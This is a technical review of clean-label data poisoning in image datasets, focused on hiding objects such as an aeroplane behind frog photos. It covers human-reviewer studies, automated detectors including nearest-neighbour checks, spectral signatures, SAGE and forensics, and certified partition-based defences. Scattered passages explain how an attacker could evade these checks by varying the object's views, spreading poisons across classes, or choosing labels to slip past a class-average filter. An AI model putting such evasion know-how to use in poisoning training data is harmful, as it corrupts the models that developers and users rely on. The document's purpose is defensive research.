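In the appendix that proposes hiding objects, Shafahi and colleagues write that a 30 per cent overlay on CIFAR-10's thumbnails is often hard to recognise, and that an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still label a frog image with such an overlay as a frog. At 50 per cent, they write, the overlay becomes noticeable. They add that the choice of classes also matters, since dogs with a faint bird over them look less disturbed than frogs with a faint aeroplane. They think an auditor who neither knows the target nor sees all the poisons side by side would probably not flag them.

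They judged their own pictures and did not test any reviewers. Instead, they suggest that readers cover the target at the top of the page and look at one column of poisons. The claims also confuse choosing the right label with finding the picture normal, but a labeller can correctly choose "frog" and still think the picture looks strange.

### Overlays and opaque objects

An overlay looks like a defect, like a double exposure, so a reviewer could notice it without recognising the aeroplane. To catch a hidden object, the reviewer has to notice that the object itself does not belong.

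Several signs could give it away. The list follows from how photographs work and not from tests on poisoned data.

| Sign | Aeroplane behind a frog | Bob in a group photo |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Too large for its apparent distance | Head too big or small for where he stands |
| Light | Sun on the wrong side | Face lit differently from his neighbours' |
| Shadow | Seldom useful, as its shadow would rarely be in view | No shadow on the wall or person behind him |
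| Edges and focus | Sharp outline in a blurred background | Visible cut around the hair |
| Setting | Many frog close-ups show no sky | Winter coat at a beach party |
| Repetition | Same aeroplane in several frog photographs | Same pose and expression at different events |

### How well people spot edited photographs

People are not very good at using such signs. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) showed volunteers ten photographs each, half of them edited. Some edits added or removed objects; one, for example, put a boat into a river scene. Others smoothed a face, distorted a building or changed a shadow. The volunteers said whether each photograph had been altered, then tried to pick the altered region from a grid.

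| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 707 | 659 |
| Edited photographs identified | 60% | 65% |
| Originals identified | 72% | 58% |
| All photographs identified | 66% | 62% |
| Edits located | 45% | 56% |
| Edits located by guessing | 24% | 17% |
| Median time per photograph | 30 seconds | 24 seconds |

Someone guessing at random would have classified half the photographs correctly. In the first experiment, volunteers found physically possible changes, such as added or removed objects, harder to detect than impossible ones, such as shadows that imply two suns. An aeroplane in the sky behind a frog is unlikely but physically possible.

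Lighting errors help a reviewer only when they are large. Nightingale and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Viewers were almost always right when shadows ran in opposite directions, but barely better than chance when the two light positions were on the same side of the room. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) ran seven more experiments and found the same pattern. Detection improved as the errors grew but remained poor overall.

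These tests were easier than reviewing a dataset because the volunteers knew they were looking for edits and half the photographs had one. If 50 poisons were scattered through ImageNet, a reviewer would see one in about every 25,600 photographs. On the other hand, someone who edits 50 photographs may take less care with each than a researcher preparing 30 for an experiment.

### Tests with poisoned images

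Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, ran a test much closer to dataset review. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each one a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. There were 16 sets, one per attack, and three experts inspected each set. They saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

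The experts missed 8.33 per cent of the poisons that had only a false label, 10.8 per cent of those with both a false label and an altered image, and more than 86 per cent of those with an altered image and a correct label. They also flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean images on average. If that average holds when the poisons are correctly labelled, an expert would flag at most 14 of the 100 poisons and about 82 clean images, hardly better than flagging images at random.

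Some faint changes are invisible to people. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to pick the one poisoned image out of each group of five. They did no better than chance, even after being told what backdoor triggers typically look like.

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students, who made about 30,000 judgements under three conditions on images from 20 attacks. Some of the attacks poison training data, while others alter the image at test time or tamper with the network.

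| What the students saw | Altered images noticed | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| One image at a time, after three clean examples | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| One image at a time, without examples | 67.9% | 23.70% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people can easily detect clean-label poisons, while Zeng and colleagues found that experts missed most of them. The two teams tested different attacks, and some change the image much more than others. The students in Liu's study also judged only 20 images each, compared with 1,000 for Zeng's experts. In the side-by-side condition, nine pairs in ten contained a real change, so a student who always answered "different" would have scored very well on the altered images. The low false-alarm rate in that condition suggests that most students did look, but the task was still very different from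 searching for rare poisons. The experts' results are probably the better guide for an auditor.

Neither study tested an object chosen to suit its background. The nearest equivalent in *Hide and Seek* is a visible patch, such as a black-and-white square or a picture of a mug. Students who had seen clean examples and then viewed images one at a time noticed patches in 89.0 per cent of cases. However, the patches were not designed to fit the scene, and small ones were harder to notice in ImageNet photographs than in thumbnails. Blended overlays were also harder to notice there, so a 30 per cent overlay would not necessarily be more obvious in ImageNet than in CIFAR-10.

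A photo filter may be a better comparison for the hidden object. One attack applied an Instagram filter to the whole image, which changed it a great deal but left it looking like an ordinary photograph. Students noticed the filter 98.6 per cent of the time when they saw the original beside it, but only 33 to 39 per cent of the time when they did not. A reviewer of web photographs rarely has the original, and without it a skilfully pasted aeroplane looks much like one that was in the original scene.

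### Missing an object in plain view

A reviewer checking for a frog may not notice the aeroplane. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice an unexpected object while concentrating on something else.

Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images. The researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, where it faded in and out over five images. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on those images; eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices who did the same task noticed it either.

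Radiologists have missed a gorilla in a lung scan, where it is even more out of place than an aeroplane behind a frog, so people can overlook an object even in an absurd setting. But those radiologists were looking for nodules, which are small, bright and hard to find, and the gorilla was dark. Recognising a frog takes much less effort and probably leaves more attention for the rest of the picture.

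*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw still photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One photograph contained an unexpected person. Ten per cent of participants missed a child running towards the road, and over half missed an adult or child standing beside it. A dataset reviewer can look at each image for longer. However, the participants were looking for hazards, so the child was relevant to their task, while the aeroplane is irrelevant to someone checking for frogs.

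A reviewer who finds the frog might also stop searching early. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are less likely to notice others. The parallel is loose because the frog is expected rather than abnormal, but a reviewer who has confirmed that the image contains a frog has little reason to keep looking.

### What the reviewer has to answer

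ImageNet's workers in effect checked whether a picture contained a frog, so even a worker who saw the aeroplane and thought it odd should have approved the picture.

Asking a reviewer "Has anyone edited this?" gives them a reason to reject the image, but it may mostly make them more suspicious. In the first of the 2017 experiments, Nightingale and colleagues asked volunteers to locate an edit only if they had said there was one. In the second, everyone had to pick a region. Volunteers in the second experiment identified slightly more of the edited photographs, but they also wrongly called 42 per cent of the originals edited, up from 28 per cent. The second experiment also used new photographs, so the change of question may not fully explain the difference.

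"What else is here?" is probably a better question for finding hidden objects, because a reviewer can answer it without suspecting anything. If the reviewer writes "frog, aeroplane", an auditor can later look for unusual combinations like this one. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that hospitals expect radiologists to report significant findings that were not the reason for the scan, and that radiologists may learn specific search strategies for this. A reviewer could likewise check the background and corners before moving on. None of these experiments compared the three questions on the same poisoned photographs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

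If a reviewer asked "What else is here?" about a group photo, the answer would only be "another person", so the reviewer also needs confirmed pictures of Alice to compare with each face.

### Looking at many images together

The 2018 claim about reviewers assumes that they do not see the poisoned images side by side. An auditor can change that by displaying one class as a grid. If 50 of 1,300 frog photographs contain the target aeroplane and the software fills each grid at random, about one in every 26 photographs in a grid will contain it, on average.

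| Photographs in the grid | Average number with the aeroplane | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 91% |

One aeroplane behind a frog might be a coincidence, but three or four in a hundred images would be hard to explain, especially if they had the same markings and angle. The auditor does not need to know the target beforehand to notice the repetition.

Fitting more photographs into a grid makes each one smaller. If each photograph is 100 pixels wide, an aeroplane that spans 30 per cent of it is 30 pixels wide, about the size of a whole CIFAR-10 image. The reviewer could probably still see that it was an aeroplane but might not notice that the same aeroplane appeared in several photographs. Repetition is also less informative in classes where the second object is common. Many photographs of computer mice include keyboards, for example, so only repeated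 copies of one particular keyboard would be suspicious. If the poisons are spread over many classes, a grid of any one class may contain only one poisoned image.

### How long a review takes

The students in Liu and colleagues' study took a median of 91 seconds to compare 20 pairs of images, or about 4.6 seconds per pair. After seeing clean examples, they took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 images, or about 3.3 seconds per image. The volunteers who searched for edits in full-size photographs took seven to nine times as long per image and still misjudged more than a third of them.

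| What one person reviews | At 3.3 seconds per image | At 30 seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, 1,300 photographs | 1.2 hours | 11 hours |
| ImageNet's training set, 1.28 million | about 1,200 hours | about 10,700 hours |
| LAION-400M, about 408 million | about 370,000 hours | 3.4 million hours |

Carefully inspecting one class therefore takes a day or two, and someone worried about a particular wrong label could reasonably do it. Reviewing all of ImageNet at the slower pace would take one person about six working years, and each false alarm would then need a second look. The students wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs, but 5 per cent of the training set would be about 64,000 pictures, and an auditor would have to find 50 poisons among them.

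Hiring more reviewers does not always help. Liu and colleagues first tried to run their side-by-side test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where ImageNet's builders had found their workers. They paid 50 cents for each of 200 questionnaires and accepted only workers with approval rates above 95 per cent, but the answers were almost random. Workers called identical pictures different about half the time, and the rate was much the same for pairs that had nothing in common.

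## Automatic checks for hidden content

Software can check every image in a dataset, but its false alarms grow with the dataset. If a third of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs show several objects, a detector that perfectly identifies such photographs would flag about 427,000. If 50 of those were poisoned, an auditor would have to look at about 8,500 photographs, on average, for each poisoned one.

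Checking within one class is easier because the poisons make up a much larger share of the images. Fifty poisons are nearly 4 per cent of a class of 1,300 frog photographs, and they all show the same aeroplane. The table assumes that 26 per cent of the clean frog photographs contain a second object, as in the earlier estimate for wildlife, and that two of them contain an aeroplane by chance.

| What the software flags | Images flagged | Share that are poisons |
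|---|---|---|
| All training images with several objects | 427,000 | 0.012% |
| All frog photographs | 1,300 | 3.8% |
| Frog photographs with several objects | 375 | 13% |
| Frog photographs with an aeroplane | 52 | 96% |

An auditor should search each class for an object that recurs across its images, rather than flag every extra object. Software can repeat this search for all thousand classes.

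An attacker can make the search harder by varying how the object appears. Copies of one aeroplane photograph are easy to match, even at different sizes. Photographs of the aeroplane from several sides may have little in common except that they show an aeroplane, and if each poison contains only a wing or a tail, a detector may not recognise it as part of an aeroplane. Spreading the poisons over many classes would also weaken the search.

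Most published checks do not look for objects at all. They compare whole images, usually through the features that a network computes.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that removes a training image if its label is not the most common one among its *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* images with the most similar features. This suits ordinary clean-label poisons, because feature collision gives a poisoned image of a frog, still labelled "frog", features similar to those of aeroplane images. If *k* is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons cannot outnumber the aeroplanes among the image's neighbours.

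The test used 16 sets of 50 CIFAR-10 poisons, made with the overlay from the 2018 paper. With *k* set to 5,000, the check removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6 per cent of the clean images, and none of the attacks then worked. A simpler rule, which removed the 1 per cent of images furthest from the average of their class, removed only 395 of the poisons.

Han and colleagues found far fewer poisons with the same check. Out of 500, it removed an average of 34 to 115 feature-collision poisons and 19 to 56 gradient-matching poisons, depending on the limit on pixel changes. Those limits were too tight to allow an overlay, and gradient matching does not require a poison's features to be close to the target's.

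Attack success still fell sharply in these tests. For gradient matching with the smallest pixel changes, it dropped from 75 to 10 per cent after the check removed 19 of the 500 poisons. Accuracy also fell by five percentage points, although the check removed only about 205 of 50,000 images. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy that much, so the filtered and unfiltered networks probably differed in some other way, which may also explain part of the drop in attack success.

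A frog photograph with a small aeroplane would probably pass the check. In the simple model from earlier, the aeroplane moves the photograph's features only 8 per cent of the way to the target, so its neighbours would still be frogs. Like the caption filters for web datasets, the check flags labels that do not fit the image, and "frog" fits this one. If the attacker also adds faint changes that bring the features close to the target's, those changes might cause the check to catch the poison.

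Pictures of Bob labelled "Alice" can pass the check for a different reason. Suppose there are ten of them and no pictures are labelled "Bob". Each picture's nearest neighbours are the other nine, all labelled "Alice". The next nearest are pictures of strangers with many different names, so "Alice" is still the most common label and the check keeps all ten.

### Choosing the features

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how much a label check depends on where its features come from. They used FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, so the test involved no hidden objects. A network trained with 1,500 false labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 gave the attacker's label to 99.7 per cent of the truck pictures containing the trigger.

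The three tests used the same nearest-neighbour check and differed only in the features it was run on. The score in the table is the probability that the check ranks a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack in this case made the network classify dogs as cats.

| Where the features come from | Score |
|---|---|
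| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, which never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The poisoned network's features had changed during training to fit the false labels, which hid the evidence. The network in the last row shows that the false labels caused the problem, but an auditor cannot use it because it requires correct labels, and anyone who has those does not need an audit.

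The best check in the study compares each image with the average DINOv2 features of every class, after dropping the 20 per cent of images in each class that are furthest from the class average. In the attack that makes a model mistake trucks for deer, the check removed 2,981 images and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7 to 0.2 per cent. In the attack that makes it mistake dogs for cats, the check removed 2,728 images, but the attack still succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose in both cases.

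DINOv2 already groups CIFAR-10's classes well, so these results may not carry over to unusual images such as medical or satellite pictures, which Dey and Islam did not test. Better features would not expose a hidden object, because they should match the photograph even more strongly to the frog class.

### Looking for a group within a class

Activation clustering takes all the images with one label, sorts their features into two groups and flags the smaller group, without checking whether the label fits each image. The assumption is that poisoned images share something that separates them from the rest of the class.

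Spectral signatures look for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. Each image receives the score

$$s(x)=\big((f(x)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where *μ* is the average of the class and *v* is that direction. The software removes the images with the highest scores. SPECTRE is a refinement that first rescales the features so that clean images vary about equally in every direction. It estimates the average and the spread in a way that a few extreme images cannot easily distort.

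A hidden aeroplane probably adds too little variation for these methods to detect. If a share *q* of a class lies at a distance *d* from the rest, it adds *q*(1 − *q*)*d*² to the variance in that direction. For 50 poisons among 1,300 images, this is 0.037*d*². A successful feature collision moves the poisons nearly the whole way to the target, but the small aeroplane moves them only 8 per cent of the way, so *d*² is about 156 times smaller. The frogs also differ in species, pose and background, so a split into two groups is more likely to separate close-ups from distant shots than to isolate the images containing the aeroplane.

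The methods work much better on Alice's folder. Good face features put her 90 pictures in one tight group and Bob's ten in another, and the smaller group is the one to remove.

Dey and Islam also measured how many clean images each method loses while catching 90 per cent of the false labels.

| Method | Trucks labelled as deer | Dogs labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
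| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Did not reach 90% |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Did not reach 90% |
| Class averages with DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

The first three checks used features from the poisoned network. Dey and Islam also ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on DINOv2's features, but this did not help. For dogs and cats, activation clustering's score within the attacked class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. The poisoned network grouped the poisons together because it had learned the attack, which DINOv2 had not. Features from the trained network might therefore reveal poisons with a hidden object only if the attack had worked. A general encoder's features would not depend on the attack's success, but the object would have to be large enough to affect them.

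### SAGE

Many checks compare the training data with a set of images that someone has verified as clean. Such a set is expensive to build, and Zeng and colleagues found that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than random guessing.

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses verified poisons as well as verified clean images. On CIFAR-10 it needs 22 examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, supplies the features. For every other training image *x*, SAGE computes

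$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,j)}}$$

where *j* runs over the 22 examples, *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and *τ* controls how much the most similar examples count. It removes *x* if the result is at least 0.5. Training the feature network takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four.

The table compares SAGE with EPIC, which drops images during training if their gradients are unlike those of other images. Each CIFAR-10 training set contained 500 poisons, and the ranges cover results under three limits on pixel changes.

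| Attack | SAGE: poisons found | SAGE: images removed | EPIC: poisons found | EPIC: images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 490–497 | 769–995 | 374–454 | about 9,190 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 496–500 | 832–858 | 427–481 | 9,237–9,290 |
| Gradient matching | 480–496 | 827–897 | 57–60 | 19,405–20,174 |

After SAGE removed these images, no attack succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30 to 10 per cent.

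The mix of clean examples mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues chose the examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

Finding the two confirmed poisons is the difficult part. If 1 per cent of the images are poisons, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, an inspector who recognises every poison needs to check an average of about 200 random images to find two. With 50 poisons in ImageNet, the inspector needs to check about 50,000, or 51 if they search only the right class.

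None of the seven attacks in the study hid an object in a natural background. The closest was Wicked-BadNets, which puts a small visible patch on 10 per cent of the images in one class and leaves their correct labels unchanged. Another, Narcissus, spreads a calculated pattern over the whole image. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several other defences against these two attacks. The other defences included Confusion Training, which adds deliberately mislabelled clean images so that the network can fit only the poisoned ones, and FLARE, which looks for unusual responses in every layer.

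| Defence | Success, whole-image pattern | Success, small patch | Accuracy, small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| Confusion Training | 9.9% | 80.7% | 94.8% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 27.2% | 94.9% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE worked against the pattern attack but barely affected the patch attack, which suggests they may also struggle to find small objects. FLARE stopped the patch attack but left the network unusable.

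SAGE did best overall, but it might struggle with hidden aeroplanes. Its reference set would contain two frogs with an aeroplane and two without, so a new frog photograph could match one pair because of the frog's pose or the colour of the leaves. Comparing cut-out objects instead of whole photographs might solve this, and two verified aeroplanes could then be enough to find the rest. SAGE also relies on poisons resembling one another, as Han and colleagues point out.

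### Searching for the object itself

A search for repeated objects would begin with a detector that draws a box around everything it recognises. The simplest next step is to count how many photographs in each class contain an object from each other class. If one frog photograph in a thousand naturally contained an aeroplane, a class of 1,300 frog photographs would have 1.3 with an aeroplane on average. ImageNet has about a million ordered pairs of classes. Even if every pair occurred together this often, only about one pair would reach ten photographs by chance.

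Objects that often appear together, such as keyboards and computer mice, would top the list, so the software also has to check whether the boxes show one particular object. To do this, it can compute features for each cut-out and compare every pair of cut-outs within a class.

| Comparison | Pairs of images | False matches at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One class of 1,300 | 844,350 | 8 |
| Whole training set | 820 billion | 8.2 million |

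Fifty poisoned photographs containing the same aeroplane form 1,225 pairs, which would stand out against eight false matches. The error rate is an assumption, and the table counts one object per photograph for simplicity.

The search fails when the detector misses the object, which is more likely if the object is small, partly covered or absent from the detector's list of classes. Harmless repetition also produces matches, such as when one photographer uploads ten pictures of the same desk. For Bob, the detector would have to find faces and a recognition network compare them.

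Checking the cut-outs against the image's label, instead of comparing them with each other, would bring back the first problem. The check would flag an aeroplane cut from a photograph labelled "frog", but it would also flag any harmless second object.

### Near-duplicates and traces of editing

Ordinary near-duplicate search compares whole pictures. A common method shrinks each picture to a small grid, records whether each cell is brighter than the next, and compares the resulting 64-bit strings. The 50 poison images show different frogs, so their strings would not match.

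The same search could find the photograph the attacker used to make a poison. An aeroplane that covers 9 per cent of the picture affects roughly six of the 64 bits, so the poison still closely matches the original. If the auditor has an older copy of the dataset or can find the original on the web, subtracting one picture from the other reveals the aeroplane. This does not work if the attacker used an unpublished photograph.

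To find the repeated aeroplane, a check must compare small details, such as corners and lettering, wherever they appear in the images. This can match copies of one photograph even after someone has resized or rotated them, but it can't match two photographs of the aeroplane from opposite sides because they share too few details.

Image forensic tests check for signs that part of a picture came from another source. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the blocks in an object taken from another JPEG may not line up with those around it. The object may also have different camera noise, and shrinking it can leave a regular pattern between neighbouring pixels. A test measures one of these traces across the picture and marks regions that differ from the rest.

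Websites weaken such traces when they resize pictures and save them again, and an attacker can do the same. A picture made entirely by an image generator has no pasted region to find. Many harmless web pictures contain pasted regions because people add logos, captions and borders.

If a forensic test flagged 1 per cent of clean photographs and half of the poisons, it would flag about 12,800 clean photographs and 25 poisons in the whole training set, but only 12 or 13 clean photographs and the same 25 poisons in the frog class. Forensics is therefore most useful after another check has narrowed the search to a class or a repeated object.

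### More poisons are easier to find

Using more poisoned images can strengthen an attack but also makes it easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, measured this trade-off for backdoors. They examined trained networks instead of training images. Their trigger was a picture of an apple that covered less than 1 per cent of the image.

One detector makes a repaired copy of the suspect network, then searches for a pattern that causes errors in the original but not in the copy. The detection score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

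| Dataset and labels | Poisons | Attack success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, false labels | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, false labels | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Lukas and Kerschbaum call an attack robust if it survives repair. Their repair method trains the network further on a few trusted images while pushing its features away from their old values. On CIFAR-10, removing a backdoor reduced accuracy by about one percentage point when the attack used ten poisoned images, and by nearly two points when it used 2,000. They found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair, though an attacker who controlled the training process could achieve both.

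The row with correct labels is relevant to the 2018 proposal because it shows that a small visible object can influence a network without false labels. That attack took 750 poisoned images, or 15 per cent of the class, and no ordinary CIFAR-10 picture contained the apple patch, which could have weakened their effect. On ImageNet, attacks with correct labels were so weak that Lukas and Kerschbaum repeated each poisoned image 50 times during training.

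They also split a trigger into eight pieces, put one piece in each poison and used several together at test time. This resembles the 2018 suggestion of hiding parts of the target. At least 35 per cent of attacks still succeeded after repair, but the detector found the poisoned networks easily.

That detector would probably miss a successful hidden-object attack, because it looks for a pattern that changes the answer for many images, and the 2018 attack changes it for only one target. Searching the training images is also harder when there are few poisons. Five copies of the aeroplane form only 10 matching pairs, barely more than the eight false matches in the earlier example.

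Later work has found similar trade-offs. When Dey and Islam restricted their attacker to truck pictures with at least one in ten neighbours already labelled "deer", attack success fell from 99.9 to 1.7 per cent. With dogs and cats, which look more alike, the attack weakened gradually as the restriction tightened.

The class-average check had worked best, but it was also the easiest to evade. When the attacker chose labels to get past it, the check detected 1.4 per cent of them, while the simple neighbour count detected 58.5 per cent. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could place 579 false labels against the class-average check but only five against the neighbour count.

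*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests finished models that describe pictures. It adds noise to 100 clean pictures, which makes the model rely less on the picture, and counts the words in the descriptions that don't match what is shown. A model with a backdoor tends to repeat the attacker's word. The method detected poisoned models with over 90 per cent accuracy across six attacks. It is meant mainly for attacks that change the text, which repeat the attacker's word where it does not belong. Frog pictures with true captions would not make "frog" more common than it should be.

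### Training that limits the effect of a few images

A developer can also limit the effect of a few poisoned images without finding them. Region labels and localized cropping similarly limit the effect of individual parts of an image, but neither gives a guarantee.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer one. Their method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and lets the networks vote on every new image. A rule based only on the image itself decides which part it joins, so adding one poison can affect only one network. If the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the next has *n*₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of images added or removed is at most

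$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

apart from a small correction for ties. The division by two is there because one corrupted network can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. An altered image counts as two changes, since the attacker in effect removes the original and adds a new one.

The guarantee covers hidden objects of any size because it depends only on the number of poisoned images. Levine and Feizi describe another guarantee, by Weber and colleagues, that holds only if the total change in pixels across the training set stays below a limit. On a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest change it could cover was equivalent to two pixels, whereas hiding one aeroplane could replace thousands of pixels.

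Partitioning can guarantee predictions on photographs against only a small number of added or removed training images. For at least half of the test images, the prediction was guaranteed to withstand nine such changes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on a set of German traffic signs. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the number was over 500.

Protecting against 50 added frog photographs would require a lead of 100 votes and therefore at least 100 networks. Each would train on about 12,800 ImageNet photographs, or 13 per class. If the attacker had instead altered 50 existing photographs, the developer would need 200 networks with about six photographs per class, and few networks could learn a thousand classes from so few photographs.

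Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried partitioning with 3 to 16 parts on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, where a single network had an accuracy of 52.5 per cent. Even if all 16 networks agree, the guarantee covers at most eight added images.

They estimate the largest useful number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of images a network needs to learn the task. For example, if a network needed 100 images per class, ImageNet would support about 13 parts.

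Computing time is less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, and 16 small networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 for the single large one. Classifying the validation images took up to 119 seconds instead of 15.

Using many parts can greatly reduce accuracy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to just over 20 per cent with 100 parts. Better use of unlabelled data brought it back to between 70 and 80 per cent. The experiment tested classification of items in a network of links, not photographs, so these figures are only a rough guide to image classifiers.

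Levine and Feizi have a similar remedy for images, in which every network trains on all the pictures but uses the labels for only one part of them. This method withstood more than 300 false labels on CIFAR-10. It gives no guarantee against hidden objects, because every network would train on the poisoned pictures. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives stronger guarantees for voting networks, but they also cover only false labels.

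Splitting the data does not reduce the proportion of poisons either. With 16 parts, each network would train on about three poisoned frogs among 81 frog photographs, still nearly 4 per cent. Wang and Feizi describe a variant, Temporal Aggregation, that trains each network on data from a different period. An attacker who uploads all 50 photographs in one month could affect only the networks that use that month's data.
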